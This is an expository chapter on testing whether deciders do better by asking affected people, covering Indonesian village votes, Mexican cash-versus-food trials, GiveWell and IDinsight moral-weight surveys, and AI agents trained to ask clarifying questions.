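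The evidence is also much stronger for some cases than for others. Tanzania's government forced farmers into planned villages in the 1970s, and critics often cite this as an example of planners ignoring what farmers knew about their own land. Estimates of the harm are disputed. The planners left no comparable group of farmers alone, so it is difficult to separate the effects of the villages from everything else that happened in those years. The other cases provide stronger evidence because of the lottery and the staggered start of income management, but these conditions are unusual. Barnhardt and colleagues could study Ahmedabad because a union official drew names from a bowl, which most governments don't do.

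A single well-measured case can establish that a certain kind of harm is possible. After the Australian studies, nobody can safely assume that restricting what parents buy cannot harm their children. The Ahmedabad case shows that a programme can give people what they asked for while separating them from something they needed more. Someone planning a similar scheme now knows to ask whether people will be able to reach their money and whom they will be able to borrow rice from.

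Neither case shows how often deciders who don't ask end up doing harm, or shows directly that asking would have worked better. The women who lost the lottery got no house, and the Australian communities that waited got income management later. Neither case had a third group whose members the planners had consulted and whose answers had changed the plan.

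## Field trials that let the people affected decide

To find out whether asking leads to better decisions, researchers need some places where the decider asks and similar places where it doesn't. They can't just compare villages that hold votes with villages that don't, because the two groups probably differ in other ways. Suppose that half of 100 villages have leaders whom people trust, and that 80% of residents are satisfied with whatever a trusted leader decides, compared with 40% for a distrusted one. If 40 of the trusted leaders and 10 of the distrusted ones choose to hold votes, satisfaction will average 72% in the villages that vote and 48% in the others, a 24-point difference even though voting has no effect.

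If a researcher draws lots to decide which 50 villages vote, each group will have about 25 trusted leaders, and satisfaction will average about 60% in both. The lottery also roughly balances everything else about the villages, including things nobody thought to measure. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the vote is the likely cause.

In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, Olken (2010) cites Frey and Stutzer's finding that Swiss citizens were happier than foreign residents in cantons where it was easier to hold a referendum. But those cantons also have different policies, which might explain the difference in happiness. As far as Olken knew, his experiment in Indonesia was the first in which a researcher assigned the political process itself at random.

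### Votes and meetings in Indonesian villages

The Kecamatan Development Program, which the Indonesian government financed with a World Bank loan, paid for small projects such as roads, clean water and irrigation. Each village made two proposals a year, one from the village as a whole and one from its women. People first suggested ideas at small hamlet meetings. A village meeting then picked the village's proposal from the list, and a separate women's meeting chose the women's proposal. Anyone could go to the village meeting, but on average only about 48 people out of a population of about 2,200 did, and most of them were officials, neighbourhood heads or representatives of village groups.

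Olken studied 49 villages on Java, Sumatra and Sulawesi in 2005 and early 2006. He randomly assigned 17 of them to choose projects by direct vote instead of at village meetings. In both groups, hamlets still drew up the list of projects at local meetings. Voters got a ballot with a picture of each project, and women got a second ballot for the women's proposal. About 79% of eligible adults voted, roughly 20 times as many people as went to the meetings in the other villages. The trial compares a broad way of asking with a narrow one, and has no group of villages where villagers weren't asked.

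For the general proposal, voting made almost no difference to the kind of project that won.

| Type of project chosen | General, by meeting | General, by vote | Women's, by meeting | Women's, by vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road or bridge | 61% | 59% | 32% | 47% |
| Water or sanitation | 13% | 12% | 26% | 35% |
| Irrigation | 19% | 24% | 29% | 12% |
| Other | 6% | 6% | 13% | 6% |

Chance could easily produce the gaps in the women's proposals, because with 17 villages, a difference of 15 percentage points is only two or three villages.

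Villagers cared more about where a project would be than what it was. Almost everyone Olken interviewed would rather have a second-best project in their own hamlet than their favourite kind of project somewhere too far away to use. When villages voted, women's projects were more likely to go to poorer hamlets, and general projects to hamlets that were more central but had fewer people.

Voting also moved the women's proposals closer to what village leaders preferred, even though the reform was supposed to weaken the leaders' hold. Olken suggests that poor women had little say in the local meetings that drew up the list, so their hamlets proposed projects that leaders liked, such as roads, and the women then voted for whatever nearby project was on the ballot. The evidence for this is thin. The poorest hamlets were 19 percentage points more likely than the richest to propose a road for the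 women's project, but the difference could be chance. Still, the general point seems right. The decider can't learn from a vote whether people want a project that isn't on the ballot, so the people affected need a say in the list as well as the vote.

### Happier with the same road

Villagers were much more satisfied when they had voted. Olken's team interviewed five people in each village after it had chosen its projects. The share who said the project matched their wishes at least somewhat was 21 percentage points higher in villages that voted than in villages that held meetings. The share who expected to benefit at least somewhat was 18 points higher, and overall satisfaction with the programme 13 points higher. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the chosen project 0.06 fairer. For the general project, the increase was 0.09 among men and 0.12 among women. More people also knew which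 projects had won, and 84% said they would contribute labour, compared with 70% where villages held meetings.

Olken gives two reasons to think that people liked the process itself, and not just a better choice of project. First, satisfaction rose only among people who could vote, which meant both men and women for the general proposal but only women for the women's proposal. Second, the effect of voting on how well people thought the project matched their wishes fell only from 0.059 to 0.045 when he adjusted for the type of project, its location and whether it was the respondent's favourite.

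Getting their favourite type of project raised the same score by 0.055, and having it in their own hamlet raised it by 0.096. So holding a vote raised people's satisfaction about as much as giving them the kind of project they wanted.

The villagers' belief that they would benefit more is harder to interpret. Voting for a road doesn't in itself help more people get to market, although the road might last longer if villagers are more willing to help build and repair it. They were also rating plans, because the interviews took place before anyone had decided which proposals to fund. The programme eventually funded only 12 of the 49 general proposals and 11 of the 49 women's proposals. An official who used these ratings to decide which roads help villagers most would have favoured the ones villagers had voted for, whether or not they were better.

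People may also have been pleased with promises they had received. In villages that voted, respondents were 34 percentage points more likely to say that someone had tried to win their support, nearly always for a project. One village head had planned to steer the project to Hamlet Five, a part of the village whose support he needed in the next election. When he learned there would be a vote, he persuaded people in Hamlet Four to back Hamlet Five's project by promising to lobby the district government for a road for them later. Deals like this could also explain why the general projects changed so little. Olken found almost no sign of gifts or campaign parties and thinks people were more likely pleased because they took part, but he couldn't rule out promises.

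The vote had its largest effects in poor villages. It raised perceived fairness by about 0.13 in a village poorer than 90% of the sample and had essentially no effect in one richer than 90%. Olken warns that the satisfaction might fade if people noticed over the years that the same kinds of projects kept winning. Approval of the village head and the president did not change, so the vote had not simply made people happier with government in general.

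### Cash or a box of food

A donor can let each household choose for itself by giving money, whereas a village has to agree on one road. In *Testing Paternalism*, Cunha (2014) used a randomised trial of Mexico's food assistance programme to test whether the government did better by choosing for people. The trial randomly divided 206 rural communities into four groups (Leroy, Gadsden and colleagues, 2010, *Cash and in-kind transfers in poor rural communities in Mexico*). Beneficiary households received either cash or a basket of food that included fortified milk, and some communities received neither, for comparison.

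A gift of food affects what a family consumes differently from cash only if it includes more of some food than the family would have bought with the cash. Suppose a box contains 4 kilos of beans and the family would have bought 6 kilos anyway. It now buys 2 kilos and spends the savings on something else, so the beans are as good as cash. Economists call such a gift *infra-marginal*. Now suppose the box also contains four packets of powdered milk, and the family would have bought only one if it had received the value of the box in cash. The other three packets are *extra-marginal*, and the family can drink them, sell them or leave them on the shelf. They are the only part of the gift in which the giver's choice replaces the family's. The spending rule under income management in Australia worked in the same way.

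Cunha found that families given cash would have spent at least as much on food as the Mexican box was worth, so the box was no better than cash at making them eat more. Some of the ten foods in the box mostly replaced food that families would have bought, while others led them to consume much more than they would have chosen. The differences in women's nutrition were nevertheless small.

The trial is strong evidence against one paternalist defense of the box, that poor families wouldn't spend enough on food. A second defense, that they would buy the wrong food, is partly true because the box did change what families ate, but families who chose for themselves ended up with nearly the same nutrition.

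Leroy and colleagues found that both cash and food led households to consume more fruit, vegetables, vitamins and minerals, but also more energy than they needed. A planner who assumed that poor people need more food of every kind would have counted the extra calories as a success. That may have been a mistake, but families given cash may have made the same one, so the result doesn't show that either the planner or the families chose better.

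Skoufias, Unar and González found in *The Impacts of Cash and In-Kind Transfers on Consumption and Labor Supply* that people who received help from the programme didn't stop working, whether the help came as cash or food, though some moved from farm work to other jobs. Poverty fell significantly. The researchers think the programme eased a shortage of cash that had been holding poor farming families back. If so, what these families bought before the programme was a poor guide to what they wanted. The same may be true of the Kenyan women who didn't buy bed nets.

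### Whether people spend cash on alcohol and tobacco

Many officials worry that poor people will spend cash transfers on alcohol or tobacco. *Cash Transfers and Temptation Goods* (Evans and Popova, 2016), a review of evidence from low- and middle-income countries, opens with a quote from a senior official in Nicaragua, who worried that husbands were waiting for their wives to come home with the cash so they could take it and buy alcohol.

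The worry that poor people will spend extra money on alcohol and tobacco has some basis. Evans and Popova compare very poor households with a less poor group in 21 urban and rural settings. In 14 of them, the less poor group spent at least as large a share of its budget on alcohol and tobacco, so one might expect spending on both to rise with income. Some poor people also want to spend less on them. In a survey in Hyderabad, India, 28% of households named at least one expense they wanted to cut, most often alcohol and tobacco. Helping households that want to cut down would be only weak paternalism.

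Evans and Popova collected 50 estimates from 19 studies. Almost all the studies found either no significant change in spending on alcohol and tobacco or a significant fall. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that only two studies found significant increases, that these were small, and that neither study was an experiment.

They then combined the studies that measured total spending on such goods. The studies used different currencies, so Evans and Popova divided each difference between recipients and non-recipients by the standard deviation, which measures how much spending varies from one household to another:

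d = D / S

If recipients spent 2 pesos a week less than other households, and the standard deviation was 20 pesos, d would be −0.1. The average, which gave more weight to more precise estimates, showed a statistically significant fall. When Evans and Popova used only randomised trials, the average was still a fall, but chance could explain it. So there is fairly good evidence that cash doesn't noticeably increase this spending, and weaker evidence that cash reduces it.

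They suggest several reasons why people might treat this money differently from other income. A lump sum can pay for a small shop, which is a better use for money the family might otherwise have spent a little at a time. Programmes often pay women, who may spend differently from men, though in a Kenyan programme that paid either the husband or the wife at random, there was no increase whichever of them got the money. Many programmes also tell people what the money is for. In Zimbabwe, officials told recipients not to "waste" it on drinks.

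This last reason makes the results less reassuring. Someone who has heard that instruction may follow it, but he may also buy beer and not tell the interviewer. Random assignment doesn't remove this bias, because the comparison group received neither the money nor the instruction. Many of the programmes also paid families only if they met conditions, such as sending their children to school, so people were free to spend the money as they chose but not to decide everything for themselves. The average can also hide some households in which the Nicaraguan official was right.

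The pooled studies also compared cash with nothing, so they don't show whether food would have been better. Evans and Popova cite a review by Gentilini of 12 randomised trials on four continents that compared the two. On average, cash and food had similar effects on food security (whether people reliably have enough to eat), but food cost at least twice as much to deliver. A donor who prefers food therefore needs to expect an added benefit that justifies the extra cost.

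### Where goods can still do better

The case for giving goods is stronger when people outside the household benefit, as they do from bed nets. The trial in Kenyan clinics is good evidence for giving nets away rather than selling them, but it didn't compare free nets with cash. The case for fortified milk is less clear. A mother can't see the added iron or judge what it does for her child, so a nutritionist may know something useful that she doesn't. But the small differences in Mexico suggest that the giver should test this before relying on it.

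Food brought in from outside can also lower local prices, while cash can raise them by giving people more to spend. Lower prices help families who buy food and hurt the farmers and shopkeepers who sell it. These effects are probably larger in remote villages, where few traders compete. The programme affects the sellers too, though it isn't meant for them, and a donor who asks only recipients whether they prefer food or cash won't hear from them.

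### Monitoring clinics in Uganda

People can also help decide how an existing service is run. In community monitoring, residents learn how well their local clinic is performing and press the staff to improve it. Björkman and Svensson reported in 2009 that this had led to a large fall in child deaths in a randomised trial in Uganda. The result was striking because it didn't rely on parents' opinions of the clinic, which might improve merely because the staff listened to them. Raffler, Posner and Parkerson later ran a larger trial there and did not reproduce the fall.

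Chance may be part of the explanation. Deaths are rare, even where child mortality is high, so a small trial gives an imprecise estimate. Suppose monitoring really prevents 5% of deaths and the trial's standard error is 15 percentage points. The estimated fall must then be about 30% or more to be statistically significant, so any significant fall found in a trial of this size will exaggerate the benefit about sixfold or more. A larger trial is much less likely to exaggerate in this way.

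The programme may also have worked at one time and not at another. If clinics had improved in the meantime, residents would have had fewer serious failings to complain about. Monitoring also depends on residents noticing what is wrong and being able to do something about it. A mother knows when the nurse is absent, but she may not know whether her child got the right dose, and a health worker whose job is safe can ignore her complaints. These explanations are hard to separate without measuring what residents knew and what staff did in response.

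The later, larger trial doesn't prove the first result was a fluke, since the two took place at different times. But a health ministry that wants to reduce child deaths should give more weight to the larger trial. It might still use monitoring by residents to find out about problems they can see, such as absent nurses or locked doors.

### Decision aids for patients

Doctors often misjudge what patients want, so it might help to make it easier for patients to decide for themselves. A decision aid is a leaflet, video or computer program that explains the treatment options and their likely results, and often asks patients what matters most to them. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, has repeatedly pooled the randomised trials of these aids and found that patients who use them know more about their options.

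Researchers also check whether the treatment a patient chooses fits her values, because knowing more doesn't guarantee a better decision. If she says she cares most about avoiding surgery and then chooses an operation, her decision may have gone wrong. This check is a more direct test than asking whether she is satisfied. But the decision aid may have prompted her to state her values just before she chose, and she may have adjusted her stated values or her choice to make them match.

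The number of patients who choose each treatment is easier to measure but harder to interpret. If fewer patients have an operation after using an aid, that is good for those who would have regretted the operation but bad for those who needed it and were scared off by the aid. An aid can also be useful when nobody changes treatment, for example by helping patients understand what side effects to expect.

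### Satisfaction, welfare and survival

According to the formula for the value of asking, the Indonesian vote on the general proposal achieved little. Hundreds of people had to go and vote, and they chose the same kinds of project as the meetings did, though sometimes in different hamlets. Yet villagers thought the result was fairer and fitted their wishes better. If having a say is part of a good life, they gained something the formula leaves out. Otherwise, their satisfaction matters mainly for what it leads them to do, such as helping to build the road, and the trial recorded only what they intended to do.

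A decider who judges by satisfaction alone could exploit this. A village head who has already settled on a road could put it on a ballot beside two alternatives nobody wants and win the approval that comes with a vote. The villagers would be sincerely pleased, but he would have learned nothing from them. To tell whether their answers affected his decision, an outsider would need to know what he would have built without the vote. Olken could estimate this only because he had villages that held meetings instead.

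Measures of welfare and survival are harder to influence in this way, but they don't always isolate the effect of letting people decide. The Kenyan families in the study by Walker and colleagues chose how to spend their $1,000, and far fewer of their young children died. The comparison families received nothing, so the result reflects the money as well as the freedom to choose. Separating the two effects would require a third group that received $1,000 worth of goods somebody else picked, which is roughly what the food box provided in Mexico.

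## Surveys of what aid recipients want

A donor can learn from a field trial how many deaths a programme prevents or how much it raises incomes, but still has to decide how much preventing a death matters compared with raising incomes. GiveWell does this with *moral weights*, numbers that put different benefits on one scale. The unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. If preventing a child's death has a weight of 100, GiveWell counts it as equal to doubling 100 people's consumption for a year.

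Suppose the same sum could either save a child's life or double the consumption of 70 people for a year. A donor who values saving the child 48 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year should raise consumption, and a donor who values it 100 times as much should save the child. The two donors could fund different charities even if they agreed on every trial result.

According to GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019), employees used to submit their own sets of weights, and GiveWell used the median to guide its recommendations. Some employees built models of life expectancy and grief, and some consulted philosophers. They had little other guidance, because most studies of how people trade money against the risk of death came from richer countries, and the donors GiveWell asked mostly preferred to defer to GiveWell. In August 2019, the staff weights were 48 for averting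 the death of a child under five and 85 for averting the death of anyone older.

These weights were GiveWell's own assessment. GiveWell (2020) concedes that it had few employees, that they had limited insight into recipients' lives, and that the weights could change sharply when people joined or left. GiveWell therefore paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to ask poor people in Africa. IDinsight spent 2018 testing methods in Kenya, and GiveWell's *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)* (2019) reports that the answers depended heavily on how interviewers framed the questions. IDinsight also tried to estimate how much people valued a lower risk by asking what they would pay for health products, but respondents went by the usual market price, or may not have trusted unfamiliar products.

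### Paying for a lower risk of death

Between May and September 2019, IDinsight surveyed 1,820 people from poor households in four regions of Ghana and Kenya. Average consumption was $329 per person per year, and more than half of the respondents couldn't read and write. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the sample and the results.

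IDinsight first used contingent valuation, which means asking people what they would pay for something in an imagined situation, in this case a slightly lower risk of death. Dividing the payment by the reduction in risk gives the *value of a statistical life*, which is not the amount for which anyone would agree to die. If a woman would pay $60 to lower her risk by 5 in 1,000, the value is 60 / 0.005 = $12,000. Together, 1,000 people like her would pay $60,000 to prevent five deaths, or $12,000 per death.

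Each interview went through several steps.

1. The interviewer explained chance with pictures, starting with a lottery and moving on to dangerous roads and illness. The respondent said which of two risks was larger, and the interviewer explained again if the answer was wrong.
2. The respondent imagined a new disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine that would lower this to 15 in 1,000. (For some Kenyans, it was a vaccine.)
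3. She said how much she would pay for it that day, and then how much she would pay in small instalments over the ten years. Someone with no savings might badly want the medicine and still be unable to pay all at once.
4. She answered again for a medicine that lowered the risk to 10 in 1,000. Interviewers varied at random which medicine came first.
5. If she was looking after children, she also answered for one of them, whom the interviewer picked at random.

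Redfern and colleagues left out the 37% of respondents who failed a check of their understanding. The rest would pay an average of $393 to lower their own risk of dying by 5 in 1,000, which implies about $78,600 per life. The dollar amounts are adjusted for lower local prices (PPP). Other versions of the calculation gave between $66,795 and $90,453. The value for a child under five was $93,029, about 1.2 times the adult figure.

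The width of that range reflects a problem with the answers, which did not rise in proportion to the reduction in risk. Anyone who would pay $60 to lower a risk by 5 in 1,000 should pay about $120 to lower it by 10 in 1,000, as long as both sums are small compared with their income. But people asked first about the smaller reduction offered $452 on average, and those asked first about the larger one offered $668, only about one and a half times as much. These offers imply a value of $90,453 per life for the smaller reduction and $66,795 for the larger one. GiveWell notes that in an earlier field test with 94 people, making the medicine 30 times as effective only about doubled what people would pay. That would cut the implied value of a life to about a fifteenth. The researchers chose 5 in 1,000 to match earlier studies, and a very different choice could have produced a very different value.

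Many respondents had trouble with the scale of risks. On the first attempt, only about 34% correctly answered a question that mixed risks "in 1,000" with risks on another scale. GiveWell says this question compared 1 in 100 with 2 in 1,000, but Redfern and colleagues attribute the 34% to a question about three vaccines and give 84% for the comparison. In some German experiments that IDinsight cites, up to half of the participants made similar mistakes, so the difficulty isn't limited to poor or illiterate people.

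The payments also reflect more than how much people value staying alive. After Redfern and colleagues adjusted for household consumption and other characteristics, women offered about $82 less than men, probably because they control less of the household's money rather than because they care less about surviving. Some respondents based their answers on the market price of medicine, and some said they would pay less for a child because children's medicine usually costs less. This would make the value of a child's life look too low relative to an adult's.

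The main alternative is to start from American figures and scale them down for income. The version recommended in published guidelines would give about $14,000 for people this poor, less than a fifth of the survey's central estimate. Another common rule, 100 times income per person, gives about $76,000. Economists had too little evidence from very poor people to say which rule was more accurate, so even an imprecise survey was useful.

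### Choosing for the community

IDinsight also ran *policy choice experiments*, in which respondents chose between programmes as if they were deciding for their community. They no longer had to think about small probabilities or their own lack of cash. In the experiment on ages, 82% passed the checks, and in the experiment on cash, 88% did, compared with 63% for the payment questions.

In the experiment on ages, a respondent might choose between saving 300 children under five and saving 500 people aged 19 to 40. Respondents strongly favoured the young. Redfern and colleagues combined these choices with those from the experiment on cash to estimate a value for each age group.

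| Age of the person saved | Value implied by payments (PPP-adjusted) | Value implied by choices for the community (PPP-adjusted) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | $93,029 | $228,755 |
| 5–18 | $76,562 | $180,716 |
| Adult under 40 | $83,715 | $25,163 |
| 40 and over | $71,744 | −$162,416 |

The negative value comes from the statistical model. Many respondents chose to save the younger group no matter how many more older people they could have saved instead. The model assumes that every extra life in an age group adds the same amount, so it fit those choices best by giving older people a value below zero. In interviews, nobody argued that saving an older person would be bad. People said that children were weak and had no voice, that older people had already had their share of life, and that a child might support the family one day.

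IDinsight's *Ethical reasoning of survey respondents in Ghana and Kenya* describes a Ghanaian farmer, under the pseudonym Attah, who would save a sick child rather than give money to the child's poor family. If the sick person were an adult, he would choose the money, because an adult too ill to work can't support the household anyway.

The respondents' average age was 40, so many of them were giving low priority to people like themselves, which makes it less likely that they were favouring their own interests. But the two methods measure different things. A woman who says what she would pay to lower her own risk is describing what matters to her, which she probably knows better than GiveWell does. She is expressing a view about fairness when she decides whose lives the village should save, and someone could disagree with that view while accepting that she knows her own interests best.

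### People who never chose cash

The experiment on cash asked respondents to choose between programmes. For example, Programme A saves six children under five and gives $1,000 each to five families, while Programme B saves five children and gives $1,000 each to ten families. A respondent who picks B thinks that five more transfers are worth more than saving one more child. If she picks A, the interviewer can offer B again with more transfers.

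The point at which a respondent switches from saving a child to giving cash transfers shows roughly how much she values a life. If she would save the extra child over 30 more transfers of $1,000, but would choose 60 more transfers over the child, she values the child's life at between $30,000 and $60,000. A respondent who still chooses the child over 10,000 transfers, the most that IDinsight offered, values it at more than about $10 million, and his answers set no upper limit.

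About 38% of respondents never switched to cash (24% in Kenya and 52% in Ghana). Such people can dominate an average. If six people out of ten value a life at $30,000 and the other four never switch, counting those four at $10 million gives an average of about $4 million, while leaving them out gives $30,000.

Redfern and colleagues used only each person's first three choices, which avoids entering $10 million for anybody, but the problem remains in another form. Their model gives the probability of choosing A over B as

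Pr(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aL + bC))

where L is how many more lives A saves and C is how many more transfers it gives (a negative number if B gives more). The choices determine a and b, and a/b is the value of a life in transfers. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.01, a life is worth 90 transfers. People who ignore the number of transfers push b towards zero, and when b is that small, a slight change in it has a huge effect on the ratio. If b were 0.001, a life would be worth 900 transfers.

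The estimate for the whole sample was 91 transfers per life, with a standard error of 44. The separate estimates for Kenya (14.5, with a standard error of 67) and Ghana (201, with a standard error of 1,352) are too imprecise to be useful.

A median would be steadier, because it depends only on the person in the middle. According to GiveWell, 8% of respondents always chose cash and 54% switched, about half of them at $30,000 or less. The middle respondent therefore switched at somewhat above $30,000, however highly the people who never switched value a life. In Ghana, more than half never switched, so the median has no upper limit either.

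### Conviction or rejection of the question

People who refused every offer of cash may have meant what they said. Some told interviewers that life is sacred and cannot be compared with money. If so, their answers express a real moral view, but it gives saving lives strict priority over cash rather than a relative weight. A donor who followed it strictly would fund no cash programme while there was another child to save. GiveWell thinks that if this view were right, governments and other institutions in poorer countries should act very differently from how they do now.

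Other people seem to have rejected the question. Some who never switched doubted that the cash would reach families or be used well, so they weren't comparing a child's life with the benefit the researchers had in mind. Patience, another Ghanaian whom IDinsight interviewed, preferred bed nets to cash because she expected people, herself included, to spend the money on alcohol and food. She said she would rather get fertiliser because she could use it only on the farm. Ali, a guard in Kenya, chose cash over nets and called poverty "a disease that is worse than malaria".

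Patience's worry about alcohol rests on a factual belief that the trials Evans and Popova reviewed do little to support. A donor could reasonably give that part of her answer less weight while taking seriously what she says about her own spending. Respondents may also have feared that choosing cash would make them look callous to the interviewer.

Respondents who refused the cash may have valued life highly, but they could as easily have thought that cash does little good. The $1,000 transfers that Walker and colleagues studied roughly halved infant deaths. If that result holds elsewhere, 10,000 such transfers would probably save many children. Someone who cared only about saving lives should then have taken the cash, though nobody could have known this in 2019.

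Respondents also named limited sums when interviewers asked what they would pay to lower their own risk or their child's. This suggests that the form of the question strongly affected whether people would compare lives with money. It doesn't prove that the people who refused to trade lives for cash were inconsistent, since a mother can't pay money she doesn't have, and many people think that failing to remove a small risk is different from leaving a child to die.

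### The 2025 pilots

GiveWell paid IDinsight $299,083 in 2025 to review newer research and try to improve the questions. *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* says that GiveWell's weights depend heavily on how people who never switch are treated. GiveWell's main worry was that the new answers might be as hard to interpret as the old ones.

IDinsight began with interviews in Homa Bay, Kenya, in March 2025, then ran larger pilots in Machakos, Kenya, and Bahraich, northern India. Its paper *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* lists the remedies IDinsight tried. Several were meant to reduce *hypothetical bias*, the gap between what people say they would do in an imagined situation and what they would do if the choice were real.

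- In a teach-back, the respondent explains the question in her own words, so that the interviewer can hear what she has misunderstood. A certainty scale records how sure she is of her answer.
- A "cheap talk" script warns people, before they answer, that imagined choices often differ from real ones. Some respondents also got extra time to think.
- Under the "Bayesian truth serum", people predict how others will answer as well as answering for themselves, and earn more if their own answer proves more common than the group predicted.
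- With inferred valuation, people say what others would choose, which may free them from the wish to look good.

None of these made people's answers more consistent than in 2019. About a quarter of respondents still said that no number of transfers would persuade them to give up saving one more child. That is about the same as the 24% in Kenya in the earlier survey, whose overall figure of 38% also included Ghana. GiveWell had planned for about 100 people in each country. In a group of that size, a share of 25% has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, so the pilots could have missed a small improvement.

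The remedies probably failed because they address other problems. A teach-back helps people who misunderstood the question, and a script about imagined choices helps people who answer carelessly. Neither gives people who think the comparison is wrong a reason to make it. The rewards also can't depend on whether an answer is true, because nobody can check how much a respondent values a life. Researchers can pay respondents for predicting other people's answers, but those people may be refusing the question too.

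Other questions in the pilots give some evidence of why people refuse. When IDinsight asked respondents to choose between cash for some families and preventing anaemia in children, many again refused to name any number of transfers. When the alternative to cash was access to family planning for a young woman who wasn't pregnant, nearly everybody refused. A belief that life is sacred doesn't readily explain these refusals. People may have had equally firm convictions about a woman's right to contraception, but refusals over such different benefits make it more likely that part of the problem is choosing between cash and anything else in this format.

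IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* reports that many people explained their choices by citing moral duties, which supports the other reading. Both readings are probably right about some respondents, but the shares are unknown. A survey could estimate them by replacing the cash with goods that people trust will arrive and counting how many still refuse.

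IDinsight concluded that the payment questions from 2019 remain the best method for comparing lives with income, and that the similar results in Kenya make them more credible. The similarity shows that the 2019 answers weren't due to chance, but people who misjudge small risks in the same way in both years will also give similar answers. IDinsight suggests that future surveys let people discuss the question in groups and reconsider. This might help those who found the question strange, though a group can also pressure members who disagree.

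### How the answers changed GiveWell's weights

To turn the survey results into moral weights, IDinsight took the value of a life in ordinary dollars and divided it by $286, its estimate of the cost of doubling one poor person's consumption for a year. The payments imply a value of $40,763 for a child under five, so the weight is 40,763 / 286, or about 143.

| Source of the weights | Averting a death under 5 | Averting a death at 5 or over |
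|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's staff, August 2019 | 48 | 85 |
| Survey, payment questions | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choices for the community | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell, November 2019 | 100 | 100 |
| GiveWell, 2020 (deaths from malaria) | 117 | 83 |

GiveWell doubled the weight for young children but stayed below both survey estimates. It cited other arguments for valuing health more highly relative to income. The staff had favoured older people, while the respondents favoured young children. GiveWell at first treated all deaths equally because it was so uncertain about how to weigh age.

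GiveWell wanted finer distinctions between ages, particularly for babies, than the survey could provide. In the detailed results, children of seven and eight had much higher values than children of six and nine, which looks like chance in small samples. So in 2020 GiveWell surveyed about 70 of its largest donors on how they would choose between saving people of different ages. It gave their answers a weight of 60%, those of one staff member 10%, and a standard measure of the years of life lost 30%. This last measure also served as a proxy for the answers of the Ghanaian and Kenyan villagers, which it broadly resembled, so the villagers' opinions, unlike the donors', counted only indirectly.

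GiveWell relied on donors because they were quick and cheap to survey and because it wanted them to know what their money was for. But donors know little about recipients' lives, as GiveWell (2025) acknowledges, and those surveyed varied little in race, income and country. IDinsight suggests that GiveWell may be among the world's "most democratic private philanthropic foundations". Few foundations ask poor people how to weigh lives against income, but GiveWell gave its donors' views the most weight on age.

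The weights as of July 2025 still combined these sources, and were 84 for a newborn, 134 for a child of five and 86 for an adult of forty. IDinsight says the 2019 survey led GiveWell to give more to health charities. But GiveWell wrote that year that the new weights had no major effect on how it recommended dividing money among charities, and that a test with other plausible weights gave similar results. The weights could matter more now that GiveWell considers a wider range of programmes. It expects that doubling the value it places on consumption would lead it to fund more programmes that raise incomes.

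Before the 2025 pilots, GiveWell estimated a 70% chance that it would pay for another full survey. If it did, it estimated only a 15% chance that the results would change the value of saving a young child's life, relative to doubling consumption, by more than half. But a smaller change could still redirect some grants, and in 2019 the earlier survey's results had contradicted the staff's view on whether to prioritize children or adults.

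### Asking whether aid met people's needs

Aid agencies can ask people in wars and natural disasters whether the aid they received met their most important needs. This question is easier because people can answer it from experience, without having to imagine a disease or run a village budget. If a family says it got blankets when it needed a doctor, the agency can't tell from this how many blankets a doctor's visit is worth, but it may not need to know that to see that it sent the wrong aid.

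An agency can also ask whether anything changed after people complained, which directly tests whether it fixes problems. Suppose 100 people complain that a distribution point is too far away, 80 get a reply, and 10 later find a closer one. The agency's records might show that it handled 80% of complaints, while only 10% of the people who complained were better off.

Surveys that ask either question can miss complaints. People who depend on the next delivery may not want to criticise whoever brings it, so it helps if the interviewer doesn't work for the agency. A survey that samples from the list of recipients also leaves out everyone the aid never reached, who may have the most to complain about.

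## Experiments with AI agents that ask questions

An AI agent can write new questions for each user, while a survey team has to write its questions in advance. In generative elicitation, a language model writes its own questions and uses the answers to decide what to ask next. It might ask a traveller what matters to her about a trip, or describe a particular flight and ask whether she would take it. Users will tolerate only a few questions, so the model needs a way to choose which ones to ask.

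### Picking the most informative question

In one method, the agent asks the question whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Suppose a traveller asks for a flight to Rome on Friday. The agent writes eight versions of what she might mean, treats them as equally likely, and works out how she would answer each candidate question under each version. If she would say yes under four versions and no under the other four, her answer will halve the list. If she would say yes under only one, she will probably say no, which rules out only that version.

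The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each version and the sum runs over all of them. A question's expected information gain is H now, minus the average H after the answer. Eight equally likely versions have an entropy of 3 bits. The question that halves the list leaves 2 bits whatever she answers, so it gains 1 bit. The question that singles out one version gains only about 0.54.

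This method can pick a useless question. Suppose the program assigns equal probability to the traveller going for work or on holiday, and a probability of 0.6 to her being glad of a cheap flight with an overnight stopover. Asking about the purpose of the trip gains 1 bit of information and asking about the stopover gains 0.97, so the program asks about the purpose. But if the same flight is best for work and for a holiday, her answer doesn't affect which flight to book, whereas the answer about the stopover was worth 4.8 in the earlier booking example. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the game Battleship in which asking highly informative questions did not by itself improve play.

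### Training an agent to ask

To calculate information gain, an agent needs a list of possibilities with probabilities, which it seldom has for an open-ended task. Developers can instead reward the agent for good questions during training. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, with a model that works on software faults and searches documents for answers. They used one language model to rewrite precise requests as vague ones, and another to play the user. The simulated user had the precise request, while the agent had the vague one and needed to ask for whatever it left out.

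The agent earned a reward for completing the task, with adjustments for its questions:

- a bonus of 0.05 if the simulated user could answer all of them from the precise request;
- a penalty of 0.1 for each question that the user could not answer;
- a penalty of 0.5 for each question that would make the user do extra work, such as reading through the code.

The agent also gained reward for respecting the user's preferences about being asked questions and lost reward for ignoring them. Some simulated users wanted no questions, and others wanted them only at the start. The agent attempted each task several times, and training made it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that earned more reward than average.

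When given a vague request to find the code causing a fault, the agent asked at least one question half the time before training and every time after it. After training, it still asked few questions when the request was precise. Its accuracy rose from 38.6 to 56.3 out of 100. Before training, letting the agent ask questions had not helped, because it asked poor ones.

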